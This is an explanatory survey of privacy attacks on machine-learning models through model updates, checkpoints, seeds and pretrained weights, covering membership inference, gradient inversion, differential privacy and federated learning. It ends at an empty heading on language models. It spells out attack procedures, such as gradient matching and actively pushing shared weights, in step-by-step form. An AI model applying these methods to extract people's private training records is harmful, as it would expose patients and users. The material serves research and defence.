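# Privacy attacks that use access to a model's training: updates, checkpoints, random seeds and pretrained weights

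## What training exposes and how leakage is measured

A privacy attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to learn something about the records it was trained on, such as chest X-rays, private messages or source code containing passwords. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and these keep traces of individual records along with general patterns. Most research assumes that the attacker can only query or download the finished model. A smaller body of work studies attackers who know more about how the model was made. They may have the changes that training made to the weights, copies of the model saved partway through, the random numbers used in the run, or the pretrained model from which someone else's model started.

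Security researchers write down their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, knows, can change and wants to learn. The lecture notes in MIT's *Data Privacy and Security* work through one for a hospital that publishes a model for predicting which patients will need intensive care. The hospital might assume that an attacker has the model's full weights and similar data from other institutions, but that nobody outside can get the intermediate copies of the weights it saved during training. Attacks that use access to training apply when that last assumption is false.

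### One training run

A run starts from random weights. The random seed, a number that fixes the run's pseudorandom choices, determines them, and usually the order of the data and any added noise too. Training then goes in steps. At each step the program picks a random batch B of records and computes, for each record x, a loss ℓ(θ, x) that measures how badly the current weights θ predict it. From the loss it computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves the weights a small distance the other way:

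θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, x), summed over the records x in B

Here η is the learning rate, a small constant. This procedure is called mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, and *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the usual way to train a neural network.

The training data affect the weights only through that sum. A model update is the change in the weights over one or more steps, or the gradient that produces that change. Anyone who has θₜ, θₜ₊₁ and η can recover the batch's average gradient by subtracting one set of weights from the other and dividing by η. If the batch held a single record, the result depends on that record and on weights the attacker already knows, and researchers have recovered images and text from such gradients. In a batch of a thousand records, each record's gradient counts for a thousandth of the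 average. Optimisers with momentum complicate the calculation because they mix in gradients from earlier steps.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash and pick the best version afterwards. Subtracting one checkpoint from another a thousand steps later gives an attacker the sum of a thousand updates, each computed at slightly different weights. This sum contains much less information than the individual updates.

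Training is often followed by a second run, called fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a pretrained model, the base model, on a smaller and often more private dataset. The equation stays the same, but the starting weights are now known, and anyone can download them if the base model is openly released. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA freezes the base model and trains small low-rank matrices added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, the fine-tuned layer uses W + BA, where B might be 4,096 × 8 and A 8 × 4,096. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. In the standard set-up, A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the fine-tuned model starts out identical to the base model. An observer of LoRA training gets a much smaller update, but BA becomes nonzero only through training on the private data.

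### Who sees what

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals or phones keep their data and send model updates to a server, which combines them and sends back a new model. The server can therefore observe the updates, and the participants can observe each new model. Other ways of building and sharing models create additional kinds of observer.

| Observer | Sees | Normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
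| Federated server | Each participant's update in every round, and the combined model | The participants' records |
| Federated participant | The combined model in every round, and its own updates | The other participants' separate updates |
| Downloader of open checkpoints | Saved models from many points in a run, sometimes with the code and the seed | Single updates, since the checkpoints lie many steps apart |
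| Base-model publisher | The weights from which other people's fine-tuning starts, which it also chose | The fine-tuning run, and the result unless its owner releases or serves it |
| Insider | Potentially everything: gradients, checkpoints, logs, seeds | Sometimes, permission to open the data |
| Thief | Whatever was on the machine | Whatever the owner kept elsewhere |

These positions overlap. If only two hospitals train together and the server simply averages their updates, each can subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's. Some federated systems use cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, which puts the server closer to a participant's position. Researchers often assume the server is honest-but-curious, meaning it follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* points to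 a further case, outsourced training, in which the operator of an external server can inspect a hospital's model while it trains.

Researchers still disagree about how realistic these attacks are. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Nature, June 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues call access to parameter updates during training an objectively larger threat than the one they examine, but set it aside as unrealistic for careful deployments.

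Fireworks AI, whose machines other firms use to run and train models, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. According to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said the first intrusion reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) instead ties the datasets to the second intrusion, on October 24, when the attackers reached development machines through an outside cloud provider. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, specifies the weights of unfinished models, which are checkpoints.

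Outsiders did obtain checkpoints, which MIT's hypothetical hospital assumed were out of reach. They also took the datasets directly, so they had no need to infer anything from weights. Notion, a software company and one of the affected customers, reports in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the affected data included chat transcripts. The breach is good evidence that checkpoints leak, but none of these reports describes anyone reconstructing data from the models, so it doesn't show that criminals attack checkpoints for training data. Attacks on checkpoints and updates matter more when an attacker can't take the data directly, because the data are stored elsewhere, the owner has deleted them, or, as in federated learning, they never left the participant.

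### Membership inference as a game

Comparing attacks requires a task with a right answer, and the standard one is membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a training set from some population, trains a model on it and flips a coin. Depending on the result, the challenger picks either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model and draw more data from the population, and must guess the result of the flip. Richer threat models change only what the attacker can see before guessing, which could be a series of checkpoints, the gradients or the seed.

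The simplest attack guesses that a record is a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, because training lowers the loss on training records. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should be most certain. That is slightly worse than chance. Many photographs are so easy to classify that any decent model has a low loss on them, whether or not they were in its training set. The attack can reliably identify only non-members, by their high loss.

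Average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses randomly about the rest, and one that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but the second is useless. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR), meaning the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, such as one in a thousand. The loss attack's TPR at a low FPR is zero on the CIFAR-10 model.

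### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

To do better, an attacker needs to know what loss to expect on this particular record if the model had never trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to find this out with shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so it can label that model's outputs "in" or "out". It then trains a classifier on the labelled outputs to judge from the target's output whether a record was in its training data.

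Carlini and colleagues kept the shadow models and replaced the classifier with a statistical test for each record. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, runs as follows for a record x with correct label y:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of the population, half of them with x in the training set and half without.
2. Query each for p, the probability that it assigns to y, and convert that to log(p / (1 − p)). The conversion matters because raw probabilities crowd against 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
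3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models, which takes only two means and two variances.
4. Query the target model once, convert its answer in the same way, and divide the density of that value under the "in" curve by its density under the "out" curve.

A high ratio suggests membership. LiRA uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test between two fully specified hypotheses catches more true cases at the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates that ideal, since it uses a single number instead of the whole model and assumes that number is normally distributed under each hypothesis.

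With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. The best earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues re-ran found 2.2% and 7.4%, and the method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% and 1.6%. LiRA's advantage was much smaller on a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, where it found 1.4% and the next-best attack found 1.1%. The attacks differ less in average accuracy, with LiRA at 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and the plain loss threshold at 59.4%.

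Most of the compute goes into the shadow models, and step 1 requires the attacker to train new ones after choosing the record. An offline variant skips the "in" models and tests only whether the target's confidence is surprisingly high for a model that never trained on x. Its true-positive rate is at most a fifth lower at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The later Robust Membership Inference Attack, which Knolle and colleagues use in part of their study, reduces the compute further because it needs only one or two such reference models.

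### Why membership can matter

The other main goal of these attacks is reconstruction, which means recovering the content of a training record, exactly or approximately. Reconstruction gives the attacker content he did not have, whereas in membership inference he already holds the record, or something close to it, and learns only whether it was in the training set. Some attacks combine the two. MIT's notes describe attacks that extract training text from a language model by sampling a large number of passages from it and then using membership inference to pick out those that probably came from the training set.

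Revealing only whether someone's data was used to train a model, a single bit of information, can be enough to harm them. MIT's example is a model trained only on data from patients with HIV, so that membership reveals the diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues point to an existing model that predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so membership again reveals a diagnosis. They acknowledge that the same bit may be harmless for a model trained on a general hospital population.

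They studied how the risk varies across patients. For each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They scored each record by the probability that a model trained with it is more confident on it than a model trained without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certain detection. A patient's score is the highest among that patient's records, because detecting one record is enough to expose the patient.

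The attacks looked little better than guessing across whole datasets, but they worked almost every time on a small group of patients. This group was larger for larger models. On a set of skin photographs, no patient had an attack score of 0.95 or more against a small network, but about one in ten did against a large vision transformer, which had also been pretrained on 14 million ordinary images. Rare kinds of record were over-represented among the most exposed 1%. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly thirteen times as common there as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to predict breast density.

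Knolle and colleagues also criticize the metric used in the previous sections, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. They argue that even this metric understates the risk to the worst-off individuals when it is averaged over a dataset, and they want audits to report results per person. The attacker in their main experiments needs the patient's record, which limits who could mount such an attack. When the attacker had only the patient's age, sex, vital signs and reason for the emergency visit, attack success generally fell but stayed high for some patients.

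The signal can appear even on records created after training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a patient's presence in the training data shifted a model's predictions on that patient's later records. For random forests, an older type of model, on emergency-department data, the shift was detectable for 2.25% of later records, compared with 93.53% of the training records. Across the paper's simulated deployments, models were also more likely to miss a new condition in patients whose earlier records they had trained on, a harm that involves no attacker.

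### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

An attack that fails shows little about the next attack. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about all of them, including those nobody has invented. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

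A small ε means one record hardly changes the probability of any result. The term δ allows for a small chance that this fails, and Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D contain the record in question and D′ lack it, and let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker would answer "member". Then the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, so

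TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) state the bound in this form in *That which we call private*. At a false-positive rate of 0.001 and with δ near zero, ε = 1 caps the true-positive rate at about 0.0027, so even a perfect attacker finds fewer than three in every thousand members. At ε = 8 the bound is about 2.98, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 1. The same is true at this false-positive rate for any ε above roughly 6.9. Attacks on a model with ε = 8 may still fail, but the theorem no longer rules out their success.

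A privacy audit runs an attack to obtain a lower bound on how much a training procedure leaks. It uses the inequality in reverse: if the attack beats the bound for the claimed ε and δ, the claim is false. For instance, LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would refute any claim of an ε below about 4.4, leaving aside sampling error and δ. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses such audits to test software libraries. A weak attack refutes very little. In one experiment by Erlingsson and colleagues, the mathematics guaranteed an ε of at most 10, but the attack established only that ε was at least 0.04, so the true value could lie anywhere between.

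The usual way to train with such a guarantee is DP-SGD, from Abadi and colleagues. It changes the ordinary training step in two places, by clipping and by noise:

1. Put each record into the batch independently, with a fixed small probability.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record separately.
3. Clip it: if its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
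4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the weights against the result, as in ordinary training.

After clipping, one record can shift the sum of gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to C, so the protection in each step depends on σ and the sampling probability, no matter how unusual the record is. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that gradients must be clipped before they are averaged, since otherwise a single very large gradient could dominate the batch. Clipping each record's gradient separately also makes the method slow, because common software computes only the batch gradient and needs extra work to compute one per record.

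Differential privacy protects the unit by which the two datasets differ, which here is a single record. When Knolle and colleagues trained with DP-SGD, stronger privacy settings generally lowered the risk for patients. At ε = 1, however, the risk for a few patients with several records each still exceeded the limit that the guarantee implies for a single record. Protecting each patient would have required treating all of that patient's records as one unit.

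Abadi and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who knows the training procedure, has the model's parameters and may control every record except the one under attack. Their accounting adds up the privacy loss of every step and allows each step to depend on the published results of all earlier ones, so the guarantee also holds against someone who reads every noisy checkpoint. It does not hold against someone who sees the gradients before noise is added, such as a federated server that receives raw updates and does the clipping and noising itself. Nor does it hold against an insider who knows the seed and can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

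## Shared gradients are found to reveal training examples (2017–2020)

For years most people assumed that the gradients exchanged in federated learning were safe to share, because a gradient looks nothing like a photograph or a sentence and usually averages over many records. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) re-examined a collaborative training system from 2015 and pointed out that it could leak participants' data to an honest-but-curious server. As late as 2019, however, the designers of a large federated system wrote that privacy was "enhanced by the ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates, a claim that *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) quotes and disputes.

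### The leak in a linear layer

The simplest case is a single linear unit, which multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a bias b, so that its output is z = w·x + b. Write e for the error, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with z. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂w = e · x and ∂ℓ/∂b = e

The weight gradient is the error times the input, and the bias gradient is the error alone. Anyone who receives both can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the input. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* traces this observation to Phong and colleagues. For example, if the input is (2, −1) and the error is 0.5, the participant sends a weight gradient of (1, −0.5) and a bias gradient of 0.5, and the division returns (2, −1). The calculation doesn't need the weights, the label or the loss function, and it fails only when the error is zero.

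Averaging gradients over several records interferes with this recovery. If a second record, (0, 3), has an error of 0.25, its gradients are (0, 0.75) and 0.25. The participant then sends the averages, (0.5, 0.125) and 0.375, and their quotient is about (1.33, 0.33), a mixture of two parts of the first record to one part of the second that matches neither. If the second error were −0.25 instead, the quotient would be (4, −5), which doesn't lie between the two records. A layer with many units gives the attacker many such mixtures in different proportions, and a unit whose error is zero on every record but one gives that record unmixed.

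Geiping and colleagues proved that the division recovers the input to a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, as long as the error is nonzero for at least one of the layer's units. A server that receives the gradient of one record can therefore calculate the record if the network has only fully connected layers. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which apply a small set of weights across the whole picture. In these classifiers, the division recovers only the features that enter the final layer. A dishonest server could avoid this limit by putting a fully connected layer at the front of the model it sends out. Geiping and colleagues call reconstruction nearly trivial in that case, which is why they and most later researchers assume that the server does not change the model.

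### Words and faces in other people's updates

An update can harm privacy without revealing a whole record. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who is an ordinary participant in the training. In each round, the attacker subtracts the previous joint model from the new one and removes its own contribution, which leaves the combined update of the other participants.

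A text model's first layer, the embedding layer, holds one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. A word that is absent from the batch doesn't affect the loss, so its row gets a gradient of zero. The nonzero rows therefore reveal which words the batch contained, but not their order. Melis and colleagues could tell whether a specific location profile had been used to train a gender classifier on check-in data from FourSquare, a location service, with a precision of 0.99 and no false negatives.

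They also inferred properties of the training data unrelated to the model's task. The attacker needs some data of his own, labelled with the property. He computes gradients on batches with and without the property, trains a classifier to tell the gradients apart, and applies it to the updates he observes. The updates of a model that predicted gender or race revealed whether the people in the training photos wore glasses. On another set of face photos, the attack could tell when a particular person appeared in a batch, even if half the photos showed other people. Its AUC was 0.9, meaning it ranked a batch with the person above one without in nine of ten comparisons. On health-care reviews from Yelp, it identified the reviewed doctor's specialty every time.

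The attacks on images weakened once more than about a dozen participants took part, but identifying who wrote Yelp reviews still worked well for many authors with 30 participants. Sharing only some of the gradients did not stop the attacks, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training. Record-level differential privacy doesn't hide properties shared by many of a participant's records. When Melis and colleagues tried to protect each participant's data as a whole, the model failed to train with so few participants.

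Melis and colleagues argued that an attack violates privacy only if it reveals more about the training records than about other members of the same class. This standard is also useful for judging reconstructions. They used it to discount an earlier attack from *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), in which a participant trains an image generator against the jointly trained model. The generated pictures show what a class looks like in general, and they resemble the training images only if everything in the class looks alike, as with handwritten nines or photographs of one person.

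### Following one record through training

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) objected that the membership attack of Melis and colleagues worked only on models with an explicit embedding layer and very small batches. Their own attack applies to ordinary classifiers. It works because gradient descent pushes the gradient of each training record's loss towards zero, but doesn't do this directly for records outside the training set. An attacker who has the model's weights and a candidate record can compute that record's gradient. Nasr and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate the probability of membership from this gradient, the outputs of the model's layers, the loss and the label.

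They first tried it on finished models. On Purchase100, a set of online customers' shopping histories sorted into 100 groups, an attack that used only the model's predictions was right 67.6% of the time. Adding the hidden layers' outputs did not improve accuracy, but using the gradients raised it to 73.4%. They also tested pairs of snapshots taken before and after fine-tuning.

In federated training, the attacker can repeat the calculation on the model from several epochs (passes through the training data) and give the attack network all the results together. Nasr and colleagues observed only five epochs per run because of limited hardware, and the choice of epochs made a large difference. Against AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, the server's attack reached 57.4% accuracy with epochs spread from 5 to 25 and 85.1% with epochs spread from 100 to 300. The model learns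 general patterns early in training and fits unusual records later.

Nasr and colleagues call repeated updates on the same data a key factor in the attack's accuracy, but their experiments support this only in part. The attack's 85.1% accuracy was higher than the 75.1% for an attack on a finished AlexNet. On Purchase100 and on Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records, the server with five epochs was slightly less accurate than the attacker with one finished model. They attribute the drop to averaging across participants. They never varied the number of epochs while keeping everything else fixed.

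The attacker can also interfere. In the active attack, he takes a target record x and moves the shared weights in the direction that raises its loss:

θ ← θ + γ · ∇ℓ(θ, x), where γ sets the size of the push

The attacker then lets training continue. If a participant has x in its data, that participant's next steps bring the loss on x sharply back down. If nobody has it, the loss stays high and keeps rising as the attacker repeats the push. A server can also isolate its target by withholding the other participants' updates, which makes the target's model fit its own data more closely. The table shows how often each attack was right with four participants, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

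| Data and model | Participant observes | Participant raises loss | Server observes | Server raises loss | Server raises loss and isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| Texas100 | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| Purchase100 | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% | 82.5% |

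The server's attack is consistently more accurate than a participant's because the server sees each update before averaging. On AlexNet, a participant's average attack accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. These figures probably overstate what a typical attacker could do, because Nasr and colleagues trained the attack network on known members equal in number to half of a participant's training set. AlexNet had also overfitted badly, with 99% accuracy on its training images and 44% on new ones.

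### Gradient matching

For convolutional networks, where dividing gradients doesn't reach the picture, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced the division with a search. The attacker has the model's weights θ and a gradient g that a participant computed on a private image. The search runs as follows:

1. Fill a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′ with random noise.
2. Run them through the model and compute the gradient g′ that a participant would have sent for them.
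3. Measure the squared distance between the two gradients, ‖g′ − g‖².
4. Work out how this distance depends on each pixel of x′ and on y′, and change both so as to reduce it. The weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the gradients match.

The final x′ is an image that would have produced the observed gradient. If no other image could have produced it, x′ is the private image. On small pictures, including faces, the results were almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels. The same method recovered sentences from the gradients of the language model BERT.

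The experimental setup favoured the attacker. Step 4 differentiates a gradient, which requires second derivatives, and the common ReLU unit has no useful ones because it is made of two straight pieces. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced these units with smooth sigmoids. They also removed the steps where the network shrinks the image and used random weights instead of trained ones. The attack worked for batches of up to eight images and resolutions up to 64 × 64 pixels. Batches are harder than single images partly because N images can be ordered in N! ways that all give the same average gradient. Updating one dummy image at a time made the search settle on one order.

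It also often found the wrong label. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that for a single record the attacker can work out the label directly from the gradient. With the usual classification loss, the error at each output is the probability the model assigns to that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, the errors are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. Only the correct class has a negative error, and the attacker can see its sign in the gradient of the last layer. Zhao and colleagues recovered every label this way, whereas the original search found 89.9% on handwritten digits and 79.1% on a face dataset with 5,749 people. Their rule needs a separate gradient for each record.

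Geiping and colleagues then made the search work on trained, realistic networks. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already fits the image, and that the information about the image is in its direction. So they matched directions only, by minimising

1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + α · TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term penalises noisy images. Its weight is α. On a trained ResNet, a common type of network, with CIFAR-10 images, the mean quality of the reconstructions rose from 6.9 to 13.95 decibels. Each increase of 10 decibels means a squared error ten times smaller. On the small untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had used, the old objective still did far better, with 46 decibels against 18 for the new one.

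The new attack recovered recognisable photographs at ImageNet resolution, one at a time, from a trained 152-layer network. Results varied by image, with two photographs of fish coming out clearly and one of a black swan revealing almost nothing. Some reconstructions also looked more typical of their class than the original, such as a bird with bluer feathers, or showed the animal in a different place.

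Geiping and colleagues also tested large batches and multiple local steps, which people had expected to protect users in practice. When they reconstructed 100 small images from their average gradient, most of the results were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed the pictured object. If a participant takes several steps before reporting, the attacker can simulate the same steps on the dummy image and adjust the image to match the total change to the model. With one image and an untrained network, even 100 local steps didn't reduce the quality of the reconstruction. They concluded that only differential privacy could guarantee security.

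Zhu and colleagues found that setting more than about 20% of the gradient's entries to zero, starting with the smallest, defeated their attack. This looked promising as a defence because earlier work had shown that training tolerates much heavier pruning. Random noise was far more harmful to training, and the amount that stopped the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. But the pruning result held only against that particular attack. *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to turn gradients back into records, and it broke existing defences of this kind for both images and text.

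### Help that the attacker may not have

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that the attack of Geiping and colleagues assumed the attacker had two kinds of extra information. One was the images' labels. An attacker can read the label of a single image from its gradient, but for a batch this method doesn't reveal how many images share a label or which ones they are. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so any batch of more than ten images must repeat a label. When the attacker also had to infer the labels, reconstructions of a batch of 16 images got worse.

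The other was batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. The published code gave the attacker these statistics for the private batch, although participants don't need to share them. When Huang and colleagues withheld them and had the attacker estimate them from the averages released at the end of training, reconstructions of small images lost detail and that of a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable. They concluded that without the private batch's statistics the attack works only at low resolution.

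Later attacks made up for part of the loss. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, agreed that the published attacks were impractical when participants update their normalisation statistics, and built one that works on medical images in that setting. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, accepted that a gradient alone is often not enough to reconstruct the data, and added a generative model of the data. When no such model existed, they could train one from gradients collected over many rounds.

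Sometimes the server can calculate the missing statistics. Many systems share a running average of them, and by default each update weights the old average at 90% and the current batch at 10%. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server has both averages, because it sent out the old one and receives the new one. The mean for the private batch is therefore ten times the new average minus nine times the old. This is exact if the participant took one step, and using it improved reconstructions on an older network.

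### Image recovery on current models

Valadi and colleagues built this stronger attack so that a failure would be evidence that a model resisted reconstruction. They then tried to recover 224 × 224 photographs from five modern classifiers in their standard form. To favour the attacker, they provided the labels and the gradient of a single image. Only Swin-T, an image transformer, leaked recognisable structure, and its reconstruction became noise when the batch contained two images. The other classifiers yielded noise or a faint trace of colour. Three object detectors, which locate and name objects in a picture, also resisted the attack when trained in the normal way.

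Small design choices strongly affected leakage. An 18-layer ResNet leaked its training images when normalisation came before each convolution but resisted the attack when it came after. The second version also leaked when participants normalised with fixed averages instead of those of the current batch. Swin-T's successor was safe at full resolution but vulnerable in a version adapted to small images, so results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence about larger systems.

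For some models, Valadi and colleagues found that a step towards the true image reduced the mismatch between gradients no more than a random step did, so the search had no useful direction. For others the direction was right, but the search still ended far from the original unless it started close by, which suggests that many different images fit the gradient about equally well. They doubt that better optimisation will help much. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attacks since 2020 have spread to large batches, leakage accumulated over several rounds and language models. Valadi and colleagues think progress on images has come mostly from easier conditions or additional information. They report that other recent evaluations, including *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), also find the threat much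 narrower in realistic settings than the early demonstrations implied.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports a small experiment in which an attack closely matched the gradient without recovering the private images. A participant updated only the last layer of a pretrained model on five sketches, chosen because the model misclassified them. The attack recovered all five labels, one more than the simplest rule did, and reduced the gradient mismatch by almost three orders of magnitude. But the images it returned were textbook shapes. For example, it produced a neat triangle where the private "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke. Measured pixel by pixel, the results were further from the originals than a blank canvas was. By the standard of Melis and colleagues, this reveals the class and very little about the record. When the server received only the average of five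 or ten participants' updates, its estimate of how often each label occurred was worse than a uniform guess.

The negative results are limited because Valadi and colleagues tested only one image per setting. They chose the ImageNet target because it was vulnerable on Swin-T, which may make the other models look safer than they are. They also excluded attackers with a learned model of the data, although one such attack, GradViT, has reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers. They warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the designs that leaked.

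Regulators have had to use this evidence to make decisions. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health-care providers trained a joint model to predict readmission after heart failure. In 2023 the privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data to this kind of attack, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tabular data, so the findings about photographs don't settle whether the authority was right. Neural networks for tabular data often begin with a fully connected layer, and if an update comes from a single record, an attacker can recover that record exactly by simple division. But a hospital's update would normally combine data from many patients over many training steps.

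## Comparing a model before and after an update (2018–2022)

Many companies retrain a model when new data arrive and release the result as a new version. Anyone who kept the old version, or a record of its answers, can compare the two without seeing any gradients. The idea is subtraction. If a clinic publishes a mean test result of 50 for four patients, and later a mean of 54 after adding a fifth, the results total 200 and then 270. The difference, 70, is the fifth patient's result, which neither mean reveals by itself.

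Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, extend the example to larger datasets. An attacker who sees only the mean of n records, each with d measurements, can tell who is among them only if d is much larger than n. If the publisher adds t records and releases a new mean, the attacker can use subtraction to find the mean of the t new records, so d only needs to be much larger than t. For example, an attacker can't tell who is among a million patients from the mean of a thousand measurements, but if an update adds ten patients, the attacker can tell who was added.

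Neural networks don't allow such an exact subtraction. An update usually adds many records at once, and their effects mix. Training is also random, so two networks trained on the same data from different seeds give somewhat different outputs, and an attacker can mistake the difference for the effect of new data. A network that continues training on new data also partly forgets the old data, so its outputs change even on records outside the update. The same kind of comparison works on a public base model and its private fine-tune, or on many checkpoints of one run, but research on those cases has developed separately.

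### Classifiers before and after fine-tuning

Nasr and colleagues trained classifiers on 60% of their data and fine-tuned them on the rest. The attacker had the weights of both versions and fed the gradients from both into a single attack network. Depending on the dataset and model, the network distinguished original training records from non-members with 68% to 75% accuracy, fine-tuning records from non-members with 67% to 72%, and original records from fine-tuning records with 58% to 64%. The first two ranges are close to those for an attacker with one finished model, so having both versions mainly gave the attacker some knowledge of when a record entered the training data.

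Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, tried to recover the new data themselves, with an attacker who can only query the model. The attack has three steps:

1. Query the old version with 100 fixed records, query the new version with the same records, and subtract one set of probabilities from the other. For a ten-class problem this gives 1,000 numbers.
2. Train a shadow model on similar data and make 10,000 updated copies of it, each with different known records. Compute the same 1,000 numbers for each copy.
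3. Train a network on these examples to turn the numbers into a label or a picture of the new data.

When the update used only one record, the attack inferred the record's label correctly for 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 68% of handwritten digits. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had about half the squared error of a random image from the right class. On digits, the improvement was only 22%. This is an easy case for the attack because training on one record for one epoch is a single gradient step.

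With 100 new records, the attack identified the most common label in a CIFAR-10 update 29% of the time, about three times the rate of random guessing. To reconstruct all 100 images, Salem and colleagues trained an image generator on the differences and grouped its output into 100 clusters. On CIFAR-10, the reconstructions were clearly closer to the originals than the average image of each class was, but on digits they were only 5.5% closer. By the standard of Melis and colleagues, the digit reconstructions therefore reveal little beyond what the class looks like. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with *Updates-Leak*, says that even the single-record reconstructions in *Updates-Leak* do not look very close to the originals. Salem and colleagues did not test updates of more than 100 records or updates that mixed new data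 with old.

### Phrases that a language model has learned

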